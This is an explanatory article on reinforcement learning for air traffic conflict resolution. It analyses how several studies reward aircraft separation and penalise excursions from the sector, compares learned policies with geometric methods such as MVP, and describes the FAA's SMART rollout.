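# Reinforcement learning for air traffic conflict resolution: how safety criteria are rewarded and measured

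## What a learned air traffic controller does and what it must keep safe

Air traffic conflict resolution means changing the headings, levels or speeds of aircraft early enough that they never come too close to one another. Human controllers do this today, with software that forecasts where each aircraft will be. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained computer programs to do it in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The designers write a scoring formula instead of rules for good control, and the program learns whatever behaviour scores highest. They therefore have to express safety and good practice as numbers, then check whether the formula has produced the behaviour they wanted.

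The running example is a set of experiments from *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026). The work comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

### The controller's task

En-route control covers the part of a flight between the busy areas around airports. Authorities divide the airspace into blocks called sectors, each with lateral and vertical limits, and put one controller or a small team in charge of each. Aircraft cross a sector along routes between named points, or fixes, and an airway is the corridor around such a route. The controller follows the traffic on a radar display, which in the UK refreshes every six seconds, and speaks to the pilots over a shared radio frequency. An instruction,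 which controllers call a clearance, is one command, such as "turn left 30 degrees" or a climb to a new level. Controllers give levels in hundreds of feet, so flight level 300 is 30,000 feet. An aircraft should leave the sector at the exit level agreed with the next sector's controller.

Controllers try to do all this with few instructions. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to the pilot's workload, the controller's workload, and the limited capacity of the radio frequency.

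The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, it is usually 5 nautical miles (NM) laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. Only one of these is required, so an aircraft may pass directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher.

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level, each at 480 knots (8 NM a minute), on routes that cross at right angles. One is 40 NM from the crossing and the other 42 NM. They are 58 NM apart, so no rule has been broken, but if neither turns, they will pass 1.4 NM from each other in about five minutes. This predicted breach of the separation minimum is called a conflict. If the controller does nothing, the distance drops below the 5 NM minimum after 4 minutes 42 seconds and stays below it for about 50 seconds. This actual breach is called a loss of separation. A near mid-air collision is a much closer approach,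 for which each study sets its own distance. At 1.4 NM the aircraft are still about 8,600 feet apart, which is a serious failure of control, but most people would not call it a near collision.

Papers do not always distinguish these terms. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) give their simulated aircraft the goal of passing through an intersection with "no conflicts", where "conflicts" seems to include actual breaches of separation.

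Controllers also work to a stricter standard than avoiding losses of separation. Under this standard, called ensured separation, aircraft should stay separated even if the controller issues no further instruction, so that a blocked frequency or a moment's distraction does no immediate harm. In the worked case, the controller can ensure separation with a single command. If the second aircraft turns left by 10 degrees now, it will pass behind the first at 6.5 NM (assuming constant speeds, no wind and an instant turn). If the controller waits two minutes, the same turn gives only 4.5 NM, which is not enough.

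However, the turn also takes the second aircraft away from its route, and without another instruction it would cross the edge of a 20 NM wide airway in a little over seven minutes. The controller must give a second instruction to turn it back without recreating the conflict. Even with two aircraft, the aims of keeping them apart, keeping them in the sector and giving few instructions compete.

### Reinforcement learning at a crossing

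Suppose a trained program handles the same crossing. At each time step, one per radar update, it receives the state, a list of numbers that should contain everything needed to predict what happens next, so the program can ignore the history. For two aircraft that must avoid each other, Carvell and colleagues use ten numbers. Four describe each aircraft: the turn needed to point at its next fix, the turn needed to point at the fix after that, its distance from the centreline of its route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two are the distance between the aircraft and the relative turn from one to the other.

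The program then picks one of five actions: do nothing, or turn either of the two aircraft 10 degrees left or right. The same researchers estimate that a human controller can choose from 100 to 200 commands per aircraft. The simulator moves the traffic forward by six seconds and returns a reward, a single number that is usually negative when something undesirable is happening. The policy is the function that maps states to actions, in this case a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. One complete run is an episode.

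Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards and penalties count than immediate ones. At the crossing, the first radar update to show a loss of separation would be the 48th from now, so a penalty then is weighted by γ to the power of 47. With the running example's value of 0.99, that is about 62% of the full penalty. With 0.9 it would be 0.7%, which would do almost nothing to encourage a turn while a small one still works. Designers can also penalize the predicted approach, as the running example does, so that the penalty applies immediately.

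Carvell's team and Brittain and Wei both train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO adjusts a policy alongside a second function that estimates the expected return from each state, and makes actions more likely when they led to a higher return than estimated. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, because large changes tend to undo earlier learning.

With several aircraft, the designer must also choose how many decision-makers to have. Carvell and colleagues use one central policy, which sees every aircraft and picks one action per step for the whole sector, much as a human controller would. This makes it easy to score the sector as a whole, including the total number of instructions. However, the state and the set of actions grow with the number of aircraft. Extending the ten-number state to ten aircraft in the same way, with two numbers for every pair, would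 require 130 numbers and 21 actions, and a network built for two aircraft has no input for a third.

Brittain and Wei instead treat each aircraft as an agent that chooses its own speed. The agents train one shared neural network together, then each runs it separately. Each agent receives data on its own aircraft and a fixed number of the closest others, so the state stays the same size regardless of how much traffic there is. The researchers left out aircraft on unrelated routes and aircraft on a crossing route that had already passed the intersection, and they found this filter critical for training to converge.

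Multi-agent training is difficult because each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. Brittain and Wei address this by giving each agent information about its neighbours. That information alone does not show any agent sector-wide quantities, such as how crowded the radio frequency is, so a designer who cares about those has to add them.

### The X-Plus sector

The running example uses an artificial airspace sector called X-Plus. The sector fits inside a box 120 NM across, its airways are 20 NM wide, and its routes cross so that aircraft can come into conflict. An episode lasts 300 six-second steps, or 30 minutes, which is enough time to cross the sector, since an airliner at 480 knots covers 120 NM in 15 minutes. The simulator, BluebirdDT, moves the aircraft using a simplified physical model of their performance.

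Carvell and colleagues set four goals, which they tie to the British controllers' manual and its demand for safe, orderly and expeditious control:

- Guide each aircraft along its route with heading instructions, so that it leaves the sector at the right point.
- Bring it to its agreed exit level.
- Keep aircraft at least 5 NM apart laterally, in the ensured sense, so that separation would hold without further instructions.
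- Use as few instructions as possible.

The reward includes a term for each goal, either a penalty at every step or a bonus at the end of the episode. A further bonus depends on staying inside the sector.

No single policy pursued all four goals. The policies for route-following and avoidance handled two aircraft, both Boeing 757-300s at flight level 300, and could only turn them. A separate policy handled climbs and descents between flight levels 100 and 300 for one aircraft, which followed its route on its own navigation and had no other traffic to avoid. The experiments therefore never use the vertical half of the separation minimum, 1,000 feet, or test whether a policy can resolve a conflict by changing an aircraft's level, which is one of a controller's most common moves. The researchers leave combining the policies to future work.

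The scenarios vary only within a narrow range. In the two-aircraft runs, each aircraft starts at a random position within 4 NM of the first fix on a randomly chosen route, and no pair starts in conflict. The same random process generated the training and test scenarios. A busy real sector often has a dozen or more aircraft of many types, along with wind and pilots who make requests.

Even this reduced task takes a lot of training. Learning only to follow a route took 2 million steps, or about 6,700 episodes. The avoidance policy trained for those 2 million steps without a proximity penalty and then for another 30 million with one, a total of roughly six years of simulated time.

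### From speed changes to headings and levels

Attempts to automate the controller's decisions go back to the 1970s, well before anyone applied reinforcement learning to them. Heinz Erzberger and his colleagues at NASA built the Autoresolver, which computes candidate trajectories one after another until it finds one that meets every condition. Carvell and colleagues consider ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol, the most mature of the systems built on explicit rules.

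They date the current wave of learned controllers to Brittain and Wei, whose 2019 design could change only speed. Each aircraft, always a Boeing 747-400, could keep its current speed or switch to the lowest or highest cruise speed the simulator allowed. One test had three routes with two intersections, and the other had two routes that merged. Aircraft entered at random times, so the agents had to develop a strategy rather than memorise a sequence. In very dense traffic, the system resolved 99.97% of conflicts at the intersections and all of them at the merging point.

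Those numbers are striking, but the problem was narrow. The aircraft could not leave their routes, so none could take a wrong turn out of the sector, and they all flew at one level, so none could miss an exit level. The near-perfect separation score therefore does not measure the other things a controller has to get right.

Later designs added more of the controller's commands. Carvell and colleagues report that Wang and others used heading changes of any size in 2019, and Dalmau and Allard combined speed with lateral navigation in 2020, but neither design included climbs or descents. Sui and others added these in 2023, but only for a single pair of aircraft and without the sector's wider aims. The fullest version in this survey, a 2022 system by Vouros and others, controls headings, levels and speeds for several aircraft at once. Carvell and colleagues object that its reward penalises only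 actual losses of separation, so a policy can score well with manoeuvres that a real controller would judge extremely unsafe. They also criticise much of the literature for giving the agent no incentive to limit its instructions.

These criticisms are fair, though the X-Plus experiments have gaps too. They add ensured separation and a limit on instructions, but they go back to two aircraft and treat turns and climbs as separate problems. Each design gives up some realism in one area to gain it in another, so the research has not progressed steadily from simple to complete.

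### Where practice stands

The most advanced tools that British controllers use, iFACTS and iTEC, forecast trajectories, flag possible conflicts, and let a controller try out an instruction before giving it. According to Carvell and colleagues, the tools do not suggest what to do, and the controller remains responsible for the decision and its safety.

The United States has gone a step further, but in a different part of air traffic control. On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI-supported system called SMART in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page description from before the launch, presents the system as a planning layer that predicts traffic flows and helps airlines and officials agree on routes and departure times. The "potential conflicts"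 it identifies appear to be mainly clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, on a much longer timescale than a conflict between two aircraft five minutes from crossing paths.

SMART forecasts congestion and makes recommendations, but it does not issue instructions to aircraft. It uses about 200 data streams to spot congestion before it builds up, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to act on them, and controllers remain responsible for separation. The FAA's launch announcement ruled out using the system to replace controllers or to "take over control of an aircraft", as quoted from Ars Technica in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air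 Traffic Congestion* (2026). The FAA's one-page description mentions AI but names no technique, so it provides no basis for classifying SMART as an application of reinforcement learning.

On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. Ryan reports early FAA figures of 180 rerouted flights, fewer than four a day, with an average saving of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. These figures measure efficiency, not safety. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They asked, among other things, what standards SMART had to meet in a planned 90-day evaluation before it went nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch and did not address their questions about testing and training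 in the announcement.

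## Rewarding separation between aircraft

In the crossing described earlier, the two aircraft are on conflicting courses for almost five minutes before they lose separation. A designer can penalise the policy for how close the aircraft are now, for each stage of a worsening encounter separately, or for how close their current courses will bring them. This choice determines how early in those five minutes the policy receives a penalty.

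### Present distance

Brittain and Wei make each aircraft's reward depend on one measurement, the distance d in nautical miles to the nearest other aircraft:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ -0.1 + 0.005\,d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The minimum separation here is 3 NM rather than the usual 5 NM en route, and a "conflict" means a breach of that minimum. Only the two aircraft in the pair receive the penalty.

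The middle line of the formula penalizes proximity only weakly. The reward falls from −0.05 just inside 10 NM to −0.085 just outside 3 NM, then drops to −1 inside 3 NM. The penalty also doesn't account for direction, so two aircraft 6 NM apart receive −0.07 whether they are closing on each other or have already passed.

At the crossing, this reward stays at zero for 4 minutes 15 seconds. The aircraft are then 38 seconds from closing to 3 NM, which leaves time for about three decisions at this design's 12-second interval. The policy can still learn to act earlier where late action tends to fail, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of separation 25 decisions ahead counts for 78% of its penalty. But if a last-minute manoeuvre works in the simulator, the formula rewards it as much as an early one that keeps the aircraft equally far apart, although a human controller would judge the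 two very differently.

The later paper *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) uses a reward with a similar shape but moves the large penalty. In its simulations of air taxis over New York, the reward is −1 only for a near mid-air collision, defined as separation within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Outside that, it is −0.1 + 0.0001d, out to 3,280 feet (1,000 metres). The coefficients make sense only if d is in metres, in which case the penalty shrinks to zero at the outer limit and the jump there disappears. When at least 95% of aircraft used the policy, near mid-air collisions fell to about 5% of the number with no separation logic, though that is an easy baseline to beat.

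### Graded severity

Two designs from 2026 give separate penalties to separate stages of an encounter. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, train aircraft that can hover and can change only their speed. An aircraft with no predicted conflict earns a positive reward for flying near its desired speed. Once the simulator predicts a loss of separation within a look-ahead time L, the aircraft receives this instead:

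$$r = -\alpha_c\,\frac{L - T}{L} \;-\; \alpha_l\,\frac{5 - d}{5 - 0.08}$$

Here T is the predicted time until the soonest loss of separation, d is the distance in NM to the nearest aircraft, and the two α values are weights. Both fractions stay between 0 and 1. The first grows as the predicted loss of separation gets closer. The second is 0 at 5 NM, about 0.5 at 2.5 NM, and 1 at 500 feet (0.08 NM), where Aziz and Wei count a near mid-air collision and apply a fixed penalty of 100.

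The stages fit together well because the second penalty starts from zero at the separation minimum. However, the first penalty depends only on how soon the aircraft will lose separation, not on how close they will then come. A predicted pass at 4.9 NM receives the same penalty as a predicted collision if both losses of separation begin in two minutes.

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulate two companies' delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas. Their separation reward, with d in metres, is

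$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d < 100 \\ 0.1\left(-1 + \dfrac{d - 100}{400}\right) & \text{if } 100 \le d \le 500 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A distance between aircraft below 100 metres counts as a near mid-air collision, and one below 500 metres counts as a "loss of well clear", the drone counterpart of a loss of separation. This reward has two grades of severity but no term for a predicted conflict, so it still depends only on present distance.

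Grading lets a designer penalize a near collision far more heavily than a loss of separation, and Aziz and Wei's results seem to reflect that ranking. Across the training layout and three new ones, their best network averaged 0.002 near collisions per episode, yet its aircraft spent an average of 678 seconds per episode in loss of separation, summed over all pairs. On randomly generated routes the figure was 1,569 seconds, or 26 minutes. Aziz and Wei note that aircraft that can only change speed have few ways out of such encounters, which is surely part of the reason. But a deeper version of the network had slightly fewer near collisions, 0.001 per episode, and 70% more time in loss of separation. The difference in near collisions is only a handful of events, too few to show much, but the difference in time is substantial.

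The Dallas results also suggest that a distance penalty can reward more separation than safety requires. Sharifi and colleagues compared their learned policies with hand-written rules for adjusting speed. With identical drones in both fleets, near collisions averaged 0.53 per episode when both fleets used the rules and 0.30 when both used learned policies, but the average mission lengthened from 5.05 minutes to about 7.5. When one fleet used the learned policy and the other the rules, near collisions fell further, to 0.14, and missions took 5.0 to 5.5 minutes.

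This mixed arrangement was safer and faster, yet it incurred more than twice the total penalty of the two learned fleets. Sharifi and colleagues attribute this to inefficient speed changes by the rule-based drones, which is hard to reconcile with the shorter missions. Another explanation is that the reward penalises every step drones spend within 500 metres of each other, so fleets that slow down and spread out score well even when the extra distance doesn't prevent any near collisions.

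### Removing aircraft after a near collision

In both 2026 designs, the simulator deletes the aircraft involved in a near mid-air collision. Removal stops one failure from producing a string of further penalties, but it also ends any penalties the aircraft were already accumulating. In the Dallas design, a drone following another at 300 metres loses 0.05 points per three-second step. It loses 1 point after one minute, the same as for a near collision, and 5 points after five minutes. An early near collision would therefore lose fewer points than a long period of following. The trained fleets did not exploit this, since 98 to 99% of drones finished their missions. This is presumably because slowing down to open a gap loses even fewer points.

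A larger penalty closes the loophole. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, so Aziz and Wei's flat penalty of 100 is enough unless the other penalties together exceed 1 per step.

Removal also distorts the counts. The drones over Dallas pass one of two merging points and then a shared intersection. When both fleets chose actions at random, they averaged 7.9 near collisions at the merging points and 0.10 at the intersection, where the rule-based fleets averaged 0.77. Random control looks almost eight times safer at the intersection because only about 4 of the 20 drones survived the whole trip. Comparing near collisions by location therefore requires knowing how many aircraft reached each location.

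Sharifi and colleagues use the same effect to explain why the remaining near collisions of their learned policies cluster at the merging points. This seems doubtful because more than 19 of the 20 drones survived in those runs, and so few removals can hardly have emptied the intersection. Their table also shows that all the near collisions happened at the intersection when there were two different drone types.

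### Projected distance

Carvell and colleagues base the penalty on what will happen if the controller does nothing more. For two aircraft less than 150 NM apart, roughly the size of the X-Plus sector, their safety reward is

$$r_s = \left(\frac{d}{150} - 1\right) e^{-(s/5)^2}$$

where d is the present distance and s is the smallest distance predicted from now on, both in NM. At greater distances the reward is zero. The term has a weight of 2 in the total reward, so its effect is double the values given here.

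Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022) set out the standard way to predict a closest approach in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*. If both aircraft hold their course and speed, with relative position **p** and relative velocity **v**, the time to the closest approach and the distance at that moment are

$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad s = \sqrt{|\mathbf{p}|^2 - t^2|\mathbf{v}|^2}$$

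If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart and s is simply their present distance.

The safety reward multiplies two factors, so the penalty grows as the distance d between the aircraft shrinks and as their predicted separation s at the closest point shrinks. At d = 40 NM the first factor is −0.73, and the reward is −0.62 for s = 2 NM, −0.27 for s = 5 NM and −0.01 for s = 10 NM. The reward changes smoothly across the legal minimum of 5 NM, moving only from −0.26 to −0.28 as s falls from 5.1 to 4.9 NM, whereas in Brittain and Wei's formula crossing the minimum multiplies the penalty by about 12. Because the penalty keeps changing below the minimum, the policy gets a better score for improving a predicted 3 NM pass to 4 NM, even though both are illegal.

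The table applies both formulas to the crossing.

| Moment | Distance (NM) | Present-distance reward | Projected-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no turn | 58 | 0 | −0.57 |
| Start, just after a 10-degree turn | 58 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two minutes later, still no turn | 35 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Closing, at 5 NM | 5 | −0.075 | −0.89 |
| Moving apart, at 5 NM | 5 | −0.075 | −0.36 |

With projected distance, the turn improves the score at once. If the controller waits two minutes, the penalties over those 20 steps add up to about 13 points. Projection rewards ensured separation because s describes what happens without further instructions, as the definition of ensured separation requires. A policy that intends to turn later is penalized for every step on which the aircraft would still pass too close if the radio failed. The present-distance formula gives the same score to a pair on a collision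 course and a pair that is safely separated, as long as the aircraft in each pair are more than 10 NM apart.

A drawback of the smooth curve is that it adds no separate penalty for an actual loss of separation. Two aircraft 4 NM apart and moving away from each other score −0.51, a milder penalty than the −0.62 for a pair 40 NM apart that will pass at 2 NM. The first case is already a reportable failure, although a controller should certainly act on the second.

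Predictions can also be wrong. The running example projects each aircraft along 150 NM of path, about 19 minutes at 480 knots. Over that time, a 10-knot error in relative speed shifts the predicted position by 3 NM, enough to turn a predicted 8 NM pass into a 5 NM one and multiply the penalty by almost five. The error is probably small in a simulator with simplified aircraft, but real winds and imprecise speeds would increase it. Ribeiro and colleagues used a look-ahead of only five minutes for the geometric method in their study, and still expected it to do worse once positions and future paths became uncertain.

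Planned turns cause another kind of error. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, distinguish predictions that extend an aircraft's current motion from those that use its intentions. Extending the current motion is right for an aircraft on an assigned heading, which flies straight until the controller changes it. But if an aircraft is following its own route and will turn at the next fix, the projection may report a conflict that will never happen or miss one that begins after the turn.

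The policy may also keep aircraft farther apart than necessary. In the avoidance episode that Carvell and colleagues illustrate, two aircraft on opposite routes never come closer than 18 NM, which the researchers present as easily exceeding the 5 NM minimum. In a busy sector this could be a fault, because the extra separation uses airspace that other aircraft may need. The safety formula does not fully explain the distance, since its penalty has almost vanished by 10 NM. Coarse 10-degree turns or incomplete training may account for the rest, but one episode is not enough to tell.

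### Comparison with geometric methods

The Modified Voltage Potential method (MVP) uses the predicted closest approach between two aircraft to compute a maneuver that increases their separation, without any learning. It finds the shortest displacement that would move one aircraft outside the other's protected zone at that point, then divides it by the time left to get the change in velocity. Both aircraft make this calculation, and because their displacements point in opposite directions, they cooperate without exchanging plans. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) describes MVP as superior in safety, efficiency and stability, which makes it a serious baseline for learned methods.

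In 2022, Ribeiro and colleagues compared a learned policy with MVP in simulations with hundreds of drones and a separation minimum of 50 metres. Their reward was −1 for every loss of separation anywhere in the airspace during the previous second. It included no penalty for approaching the minimum or for a projected loss of separation. Overall, MVP prevented more losses of separation. During training with heading and speed changes only, the learned policy resolved 99.7% of conflicts but still had more losses than MVP. When both methods could also change altitude, they performed about equally. In tests at other traffic densities, the learned policy did better than MVP in light traffic when limited to heading and speed changes, but worse in dense traffic.

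The policy received both the current distance and the predicted closest approach for its four nearest neighbours, but it reacted more consistently to current distance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate small distances with penalties. They also selected the four neighbours by current distance, which may have contributed. The policy's turns were larger than MVP's and pushed aircraft into new conflicts. To address this, the researchers proposed smaller penalties for minor losses of separation, which is similar to the graded rewards of 2026.

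The 2024 study by Groot and colleagues had more mixed results. Drones climbed or descended through layers of cruising traffic, and only those drones could avoid other aircraft. The learned policy received a reward of −0.25 per step for each loss of separation, which the study calls an "intrusion". The geometric method was a version of MVP.

| Traffic density (drones per square NM) | Intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres, geometric | Intrusions per 1,000 manoeuvres, learned | Difference |
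|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 | +88% |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 | +86% |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 | −17% |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −30% |

Groot and colleagues conclude that learning copes better as traffic grows. The first and last rows of the table support this, but the sign changes twice in the rows between, so the trend is less regular than they suggest. They got a clearer result by training a policy at 2,000 drones per square NM, far above any test density. That policy had fewer intrusions than the geometric method at nearly every test density, and about as many in the lightest traffic.

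The test somewhat disadvantaged the geometric method, MVP, which normally relies on both aircraft manoeuvring, because the cruising drones never did. The reward also disadvantaged the learned policy, because it penalised each second of an intrusion while the table counts separate intrusions. A policy could therefore earn more reward by shortening intrusions without preventing any. Groot and colleagues suggest penalising each intrusion once if the aim is to reduce their number.

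Another Delft study, *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning*, combines the two approaches. MVP still computes the manoeuvre, but a learned policy sets MVP's look-ahead time and chooses the type of manoeuvre.

None of the 2026 studies compares its design with a geometric method. Aziz and Wei compare their networks with another learned policy, Sharifi and colleagues compare theirs with hand-written speed rules and random actions, and Carvell and colleagues compare learned policies only with one another. It is therefore unknown whether a policy that learns from projected distance can do better than a method that calculates the same projection and acts on it directly.

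## Penalising excursions from the sector

Turning an aircraft to avoid a conflict can also take it outside its airway, as in the crossing described earlier. An excursion occurs when an aircraft crosses the sector's lateral or vertical limits anywhere other than at its agreed exit point and level.

### Why crossing the boundary is unsafe

The next sector's controller plans around expected aircraft, so one that arrives unannounced may meet traffic that nobody has moved out of its way. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air Traffic Services* (2025), the rulebook for British controllers, therefore forbids a controller to let an aircraft into another sector without prior co-ordination, a negotiation in which people with the authority to decide agree on a course of action. The controller handing over the aircraft must start the negotiation and comply with any conditions the other controller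 sets. Neighbouring sectors can also agree standing terms in writing, so routine flights need no call. If the level or route then changes, or the timing shifts by three minutes or more, the controller handing over the aircraft must negotiate again before the pilot changes frequency.

Controllers also keep their aircraft a margin inside the sector boundary. *Basic Controller Techniques*, a guide to giving headings, sets this margin at half the separation minimum, or 2.5 NM where the minimum is 5 NM, unless local arrangements differ. If the controllers on both sides do this, their aircraft stay at least 5 NM apart without the controllers having to coordinate. An aircraft 1 NM inside the boundary can therefore be a hazard, because the neighbouring controller may properly have an aircraft only 3.5 NM from it. Where the airspace beyond the boundary is uncontrolled, the Civil Aviation Authority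 asks controllers to aim for a margin of at least 2 NM.

The rules allow a controller to direct an aircraft out of controlled airspace in an emergency, to avoid severe weather or at the pilot's request. A controller who needs more space to resolve a conflict can also ask the neighbouring controller for it. A policy that can only turn aircraft cannot make that request, so every excursion it causes is uncoordinated. The X-Plus simulations contain no traffic beyond the two aircraft under control, so leaving the sector is harmless in simulation, and the policy can learn that it is dangerous only through the reward.

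### Distance from the route centreline

The running example gives a penalty at every step that depends on d, the aircraft's distance in NM from the centreline of its route:

$$r_c = e^{-(d/6)^2} - 1$$

The airways are 20 NM wide, so the boundary lies at d = 10. This term has a weight of 1 in the total reward, compared with 2 for the safety term. The last column of the table gives the slope of the curve, the rate at which the penalty grows as the aircraft moves further out.

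| Distance from centreline (NM) | Penalty per step | Growth in penalty per extra NM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4.2 | −0.39 | 0.14 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | −0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10 (boundary) | −0.94 | 0.03 |
| 15 | −0.998 | 0.002 |

Carvell and colleagues say that the penalty "increases sharply as aircraft approach the sector boundary", so that the policy tolerates small deviations and avoids excursions. The penalty is certainly large near the boundary, but most of the increase happens much earlier. The slope of the curve is

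$$\left|\frac{dr_c}{dd}\right| = \frac{2d}{36}\,e^{-(d/6)^2}$$

and it peaks at d = 6/√2, or about 4.2 NM. At the boundary the penalty is growing at only a quarter of that rate, and more slowly than it does 2 NM from the centreline. Flying at 5 NM instead of 4 NM adds 0.14 per step, while flying at 10.5 NM instead of 9.5 NM, which is the difference between outside and inside, adds 0.035.

Beyond the boundary the penalty curve is almost flat, so an aircraft outside the sector gets little immediate reward for turning back. Suppose an aircraft 15 NM from the centreline returns at 480 knots, at an angle of 30 degrees to its route. It reaches the boundary in 75 seconds, and over those 12 or so steps its total penalty is only about 0.2 points lower, out of 12, than if it had stayed 15 NM out. The larger gain comes near the centreline, where the penalty is lower by almost a full point per step.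 A trained policy can take that later gain into account because its inputs include the distance from the centreline, up to 100 NM. Early in training, when the policy still turns aircraft more or less at random, the reward gives it very little guidance for returning from that far out.

The weights give sensible results in the crossing. Over the five minutes before the aircraft pass, the 10-degree turn adds about 17 points of centreline penalty and removes about 60 points of safety penalty. The weights work less well once an aircraft is at the edge of the sector. Drifting from 10 to 15 NM off the route adds 0.06 per step to the centreline penalty. If the two aircraft are 40 NM apart, widening their predicted pass from 8 to 10 NM cuts the safety penalty by 0.09 per step, although 8 NM was already ample. On these two terms alone, the policy would earn more reward by sending an aircraft well into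 the next sector for separation it does not need.

The excursion would also forfeit a bonus at the end of the episode, the only part of the reward that uses the sector boundary itself. The step penalty uses distance from the centreline instead, which does not always show how close an aircraft is to leaving the sector. Where airways meet, an aircraft can be more than 10 NM from its own centreline and still be inside the sector. An aircraft flying back along its route would get no centreline penalty before leaving the sector through its entry point. The formula also makes no special allowance for the 2.5 NM margin, which in X-Plus would begin at 7.5 NM.

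Long excursions still incur a large penalty, because an X-Plus episode runs for its full 300 steps whatever the aircraft do. An aircraft that strays 15 NM off its route after 10 minutes and stays there receives a penalty of close to 1 point on each of the remaining 200 steps, or 86 points after discounting. An aircraft that spent the same time 8 NM off its route, still inside the sector, would receive a penalty of 72, so most of the penalty is for being off the route rather than for leaving the sector.

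A wider curve would make the penalty rise fastest nearer the boundary. Replacing the 6 in the formula with 14.1 moves the steepest point to 10 NM and nearly doubles the slope there. The penalty at 5 NM drops from 0.50 to 0.12, which also better fits the stated aim of tolerating small deviations. The drawback is a weaker incentive to stay near the centreline, and Carvell and colleagues chose their weights by trial, so the agent might have trained less well with the wider curve. A separate step penalty for being outside the sector would also mark the boundary, without changing the rest of the curve.

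### Ending the episode at the boundary

Another option is to treat an excursion as a failure that stops the simulation, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*. Their system, Diffusion-AC, produces each action by refining random noise in ten steps. It controls one aircraft in a square of airspace 400 km across, among about 36 others that hold their course. The aircraft starts on the boundary and has to reach a random point at least 20 km inside. Every 30 seconds, the system can change the aircraft's heading by 5 degrees, its speed by 50 knots and its level by one of three steps.

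According to the paper's list of settings, the rewards are:

- +1 for reaching the goal
- −0.001 per step
- −0.5 for each loss of separation, meaning less than 10 km (5.4 NM) from another aircraft at the same level
- −1 for a near mid-air collision, meaning less than 200 metres, which ends the episode
- about −0.5 for leaving the airspace or running out of time, either of which also ends the episode

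Leaving the sector therefore has roughly the same penalty as one loss of separation, but it also prevents any further penalties. Deleting aircraft after a near collision creates a similar incentive. Whether leaving results in a lower total penalty depends on the penalties expected from staying.

Suppose the goal is 60 steps away, across the full width of the airspace, which takes half an hour to fly at 800 km/h. The table gives the return for continuing to the goal, first undiscounted and then with the design's discount factor of 0.99, assuming any losses of separation happen immediately. Leaving the airspace at once gives a return of −0.50 in both columns.

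| Losses of separation on the way | Return, undiscounted | Return, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.94 | +0.50 |
| 1 | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.56 | −1.00 |

Without discounting, leaving the sector becomes the better choice at three losses of separation. With discounting, two make staying and leaving equally good, because the reward for reaching a goal half an hour away is discounted to 0.55 while the penalties are immediate. One expected near collision is enough to make leaving better. This preference is defensible, since a controller would also rather have an aircraft in the wrong sector than in a collision. The preference for leaving over two or three losses of separation is harder to judge, because the simulation stops before showing what the aircraft would have encountered outside the sector.

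The simulator's settings penalise each loss of separation once, whereas the paper's formulas apply the 0.5 penalty at every step on which the aircraft are too close. Two aircraft crossing at right angles at 800 km/h can spend just over a minute, or two to three steps, within 10 km of each other. Under the formulas, one such crossing would be enough to make leaving the sector competitive with staying.

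The formulas also differ from the settings in that they set the step penalty at 0.01 instead of 0.001 and apply a boundary penalty of 0.5 at every step outside the sector. Li and colleagues describe an aircraft that strays outside early in training and collects a growing penalty until it learns not to, which is possible only if the episode continues after the aircraft leaves. With a repeated penalty, two steps outside would be penalised as much as two losses of separation, so an aircraft would rarely gain reward by leaving. The formulas and the settings create quite different incentives, and the results depend on which the code followed.

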